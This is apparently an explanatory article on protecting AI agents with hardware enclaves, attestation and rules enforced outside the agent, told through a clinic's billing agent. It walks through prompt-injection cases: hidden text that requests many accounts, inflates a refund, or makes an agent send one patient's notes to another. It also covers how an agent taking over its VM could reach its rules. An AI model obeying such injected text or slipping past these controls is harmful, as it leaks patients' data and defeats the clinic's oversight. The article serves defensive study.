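The hashes in the third step reveal a swapped model or adapter, which could change how the agent treats patients' data even if its code stayed the same. Attesting the platform, model and agent takes 25.5 seconds in total, but Omega can reuse most of that work. Each task's input and output then add about 0.2 seconds.

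Bodea and colleagues also used a theorem prover to show that a report that passes the clinic's checks can come only from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the chips' own reports are sound, so it does not cover hardware attacks such as DDRop.

Omega also makes it harder for an operator to trick the agent into repeating a refund by restoring an old memory file. It stamps each saved memory entry with a counter that only goes up, so the platform can detect that the restored file is out of date.

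### What the prototype left out

Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second and used less than a tenth of the memory of separate confidential VMs. In tasks on shopping and social media sites, each turn took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential VMs. A turn took 7% longer than in ordinary VMs and 36% longer than in containers, which had no enclave protection.

However, the researchers tested a prototype that didn't yet have the privilege levels. They estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to an agent's response time, which is plausible because one round trip takes about a hundredth of a millisecond and an agent needs only a few per turn. Nobody has yet tested whether a hijacked agent could break out of its level in Omega.

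Sharing a VM also means that one serious bug in Omega's Linux-based platform, which serves every agent, could expose all the customers at once. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) notes that designs with a monitor inside the VM depend completely on that monitor, and that the hardware often provides only a few compartments. In Omega, two clinics' agents run at the same level, so the platform's software has to keep them apart.

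### Separate enclaves on one device

AgenTEE, which is meant for phones and other personal devices, runs the agent's program, the model and outside companies' applications in separate enclaves, which Arm CCA calls realms. Each company loads a public program into its realm, checks the attestation report, and only then sends its secrets, such as model weights or the agent's instructions.

The realms exchange data through memory that the device's operating system can't read. *CAEC* (2025) explains that this works because Arm's firmware enforces the separation between realms and can make exceptions to it. According to Forough and colleagues, two realms that share one model need 17% to 28% less memory overall.

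Abdollahi and colleagues designed AgenTEE mainly to protect these companies from one another and from the device. They assume that users trust their own devices. If malware took over the clinic's laptop, it could still read what the clerk types, because the text reaches the agent through the ordinary operating system. The clinic might benefit indirectly. A company that now keeps its best model on its own servers might let the model run in the clinic's building if the clinic couldn't copy it.

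The team had no commercial processor with Arm CCA, so it imitated one in software on a single-board computer. A chatbot query took 98 seconds with an old GPT-2 model and 290 seconds with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. AgenTEE was at most about 5% slower than ordinary programs and 2.5% slower than ordinary VMs. The tests covered only traffic between the agent and the model, not outside applications or tool calls. It's hard to know how large the slowdown would be on a chip that answers in two seconds.

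### Nine security goals

Forough and colleagues define nine goals for a confidential agent and rate seven systems against them. Omega covers the most, with five direct ratings and four partial ones:

| Goal | What it means for the clinic | Omega | Systems with direct coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input confidentiality** | Nobody else reads the patient's letter | Direct | 3 of 7 |
| **Model confidentiality** | Nobody copies the model or its instructions | Direct | 3 of 7 |
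| **Execution integrity** | The intended code runs | Direct | 2 of 7 |
| **Memory confidentiality** | Nobody else reads the agent's notes or the model's cache | Partial | 1 of 7 |
| **Tool-call integrity** | The operator can't alter a refund request | Direct | 2 of 7 |
| **Message authenticity** | Each message comes from the sender it names | Direct | 2 of 7 |
| **Provenance** | The clinic can trace where an answer came from | Partial | 2 of 7 |
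| **Freshness** | Nobody can pass off old data as new | Partial | None |
| **Side-channel resistance** | Timing and memory use reveal nothing | Partial | None |

These ratings describe designs, so Omega gets full credit for execution integrity even though its prototype ran without privilege levels. Its partial rating for side channels seems too high, because Bodea and colleagues exclude such attacks. The systems that do best on memory and provenance do little to protect the model, and combining them would take further engineering.

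### A chain of agents

The clinic's agent may need help from agents at other companies. Suppose it asks an insurer's agent whether Maria's policy covers a second scan, and the insurer's agent consults an agent at a company that specialises in billing codes. All three agents run in enclaves.

1. The clinic's agent checks the insurer's attestation report and sends the question.
2. The insurer's agent checks the coding company's report and forwards the question.
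3. The coding company's agent looks up the answer with an outside tool that has no enclave.
4. The answer travels back through the insurer to the clinic.

The clinic has checked only the insurer. It doesn't know whether the insurer accepted old firmware at the coding company, relied on an outdated report or skipped the check. The clinic could ask for the coding company's report too, but would then have to know which software that company should be running and keep up with every update. Forough and colleagues found no complete method for verifying such a chain, and consider this one of the more basic unsolved problems.

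Two systems offer partial solutions. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets Intel and AMD enclaves verify each other. Al Sadi and colleagues built MICA, which attests a group of Arm realms along with the channels between them. The clinic could use MICA to confirm that the coding company's agent can send data only back to the insurer's agent. Checking three realms took 0.6 seconds. But all the realms have to be on the same server, which an insurer is unlikely to accept.

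Companies can also keep signed records of who passed work to whom. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) have both companies sign each handover, so a thief with the coding company's key couldn't invent a task from the insurer without the insurer's key as well. Each company also signs a hash of its agent's output. In a local test with two services, the records raised the average task time from 771 to 813 milliseconds.

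This method uses ordinary software signatures, not enclaves. It helps investigators after a leak but does not prevent one. *AI Identity* adds that no standard for such records has been widely adopted.

Even in a fully verified chain, an agent can share data in ways the clinic didn't want. The insurer's agent might forward Maria's whole history when the coding company needed only the scan's code, and every report and signature would still be valid. The clinic can protect her better by sending the insurer less data.

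The tool at the end of the chain is often the weakest part. Forough and colleagues point out that neither MCP nor A2A, a common standard for messages between agents, has built-in attestation. They describe AttestMCP, an extension that makes tool servers prove which functions they may offer and authenticate their messages. In 847 attack scenarios, MCP's design made injections 23% to 41% more successful than they were over comparable connections without MCP. Authentication would show the clinic which server sent an answer, but a genuine server can still pass on a web page with hidden instructions.

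### Rules the agent can't rewrite

None of the nine goals is resistance to prompt injection, because an enclave protects a hijacked agent as faithfully as an honest one. Omega's answer is the set of rules that the clinic sends with each task. The orchestrator applies them outside the agent, whatever the model has read. A rule can restrict where a call goes, which function it uses, what values it contains and how often the agent may repeat it. In plain words, the clinic's rules might be:

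```
allow look_up_account  if patient = current_patient
allow refund           if amount <= 100 and number of calls <= 1
allow send_mail        if recipient = current_patient's address
```

The clinic's application fills in the current patient before the task starts, so an e-mail that requests fifty accounts gets one at most.

Bodea and colleagues tested the rules on five kinds of attack adapted from the MCPSecBench benchmark. Between 90% and 100% of the attacks succeeded without the rules, and none succeeded with them. In one scenario, though, the user asks to transfer $125 and hidden text adds $1,000, and the rule only makes the agent ask for confirmation. Counting that attack as blocked assumes that the user notices the wrong amount, which approval fatigue makes less likely.

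The researchers also wrote the attacks and the rule that stops each one, and the tools were simulated. The test is good evidence that Omega enforces its rules, but it doesn't show that a clinic would think of the right ones. In another scenario, the researchers used hidden text to tell a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a limit of one purchase stopped the attack. Someone has to set that limit before the attack, and change it for a customer who wants two guitars.

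An agent can still fail its task even when an attack is blocked. OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call 99% of the time in normal use, 71% with hostile text in its context, and 81% with both the hostile text and the rules in place. For a small DeepSeek model, the figures were 76%, 18% and 27%. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with the 1.7 seconds the model needed to respond.

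### A second enclave for the rules

The rules only help if the agent can't tamper with the program that applies them. Attestation alone can't rule out tampering. Al Sadi and colleagues point out that it records the code present at launch, while agents write new programs as they work. If one of those programs took over the VM's operating system, it might also reach the rules.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidential VMs. The agent runs in one, and NVIDIA's OpenShell supervisor runs in the other with the rules and the real credentials. The firmware lets the agent's VM exchange data only with the supervisor's VM. Even if the agent gained complete control of its VM, it would have only placeholder credentials, and the supervisor would still check every file and network request.

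Airlock also protects the log. The supervisor's VM sends its records to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but doesn't change old ones, and each new encrypted connection waits until its record has arrived. An intruder who later took over the supervisor couldn't erase the records already there.

On 12 kinds of task, the second VM raised the average time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and the ledger raised it to 95. Most of that time went to calls to a hosted model, which hides much of the local slowdown. Like AgenTEE, Airlock ran on an imitation of Arm CCA. The researchers expect AMD's enclaves to be harder to adapt, so the clinic can't simply rent this setup today.

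### A permitted reply

Suppose Airlock's separation and Omega's rules both work perfectly. Another patient, John, sends a billing question with a hidden instruction to include everything the agent remembers about Maria Lopez. The agent handled her double charge last week, and Omega keeps one long-term memory for each application rather than one for each patient. The agent reads its notes about Maria and includes them in its reply to John.

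The reply doesn't break any of the clinic's rules. John is the current patient, the message goes to his address, and the agent didn't look up anyone else's account. Omega's rules cover calls to tools and other agents, but not what an agent reads from its own memory. The enclave encrypts the message, sends it and adds it to the log.

The clinic could add a rule that searches replies for other patients' names. That would catch "Maria Lopez" but not "the woman with twins who came in on Monday". Information-flow labels would work better, because the reply would inherit Maria's label whatever its wording. The Airlock paper recommends such labels as a complement to its guarantees, which don't cover the misuse of permitted services. A simpler fix is to give the agent a separate memory for each patient.

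The rules therefore work well for a refund, where a few numbers determine the harm, and much less well for a letter, where the harm can be in any sentence. If the clinic writes narrow rules, keeps patients' memories apart and puts the supervisor in its own enclave, the agent gets this protection:

| | Injected text | The model's own mistakes or misconduct | A careless or deceived user | The operator | Another customer on the same machine |
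|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credentials** (key in the supervisor's enclave) | Mostly: misuse depends on the rules | Mostly: same limits | Mostly, unless the user pastes in the key | Mostly: depends on the hardware | Mostly: depends on the hardware and the enclave's software |
| **Records** (copies in the agent's enclave) | Mostly: exposes one patient's record at most | Mostly: same limit | Mostly: same limit | Mostly: depends on the hardware | Mostly: same conditions |
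| **Context** (text sent to a model in an enclave) | Partly: limits the recipients, not the wording | Partly: same limit | Partly: same limit | Mostly: hides the text, but not its timing or length | Mostly: same conditions |
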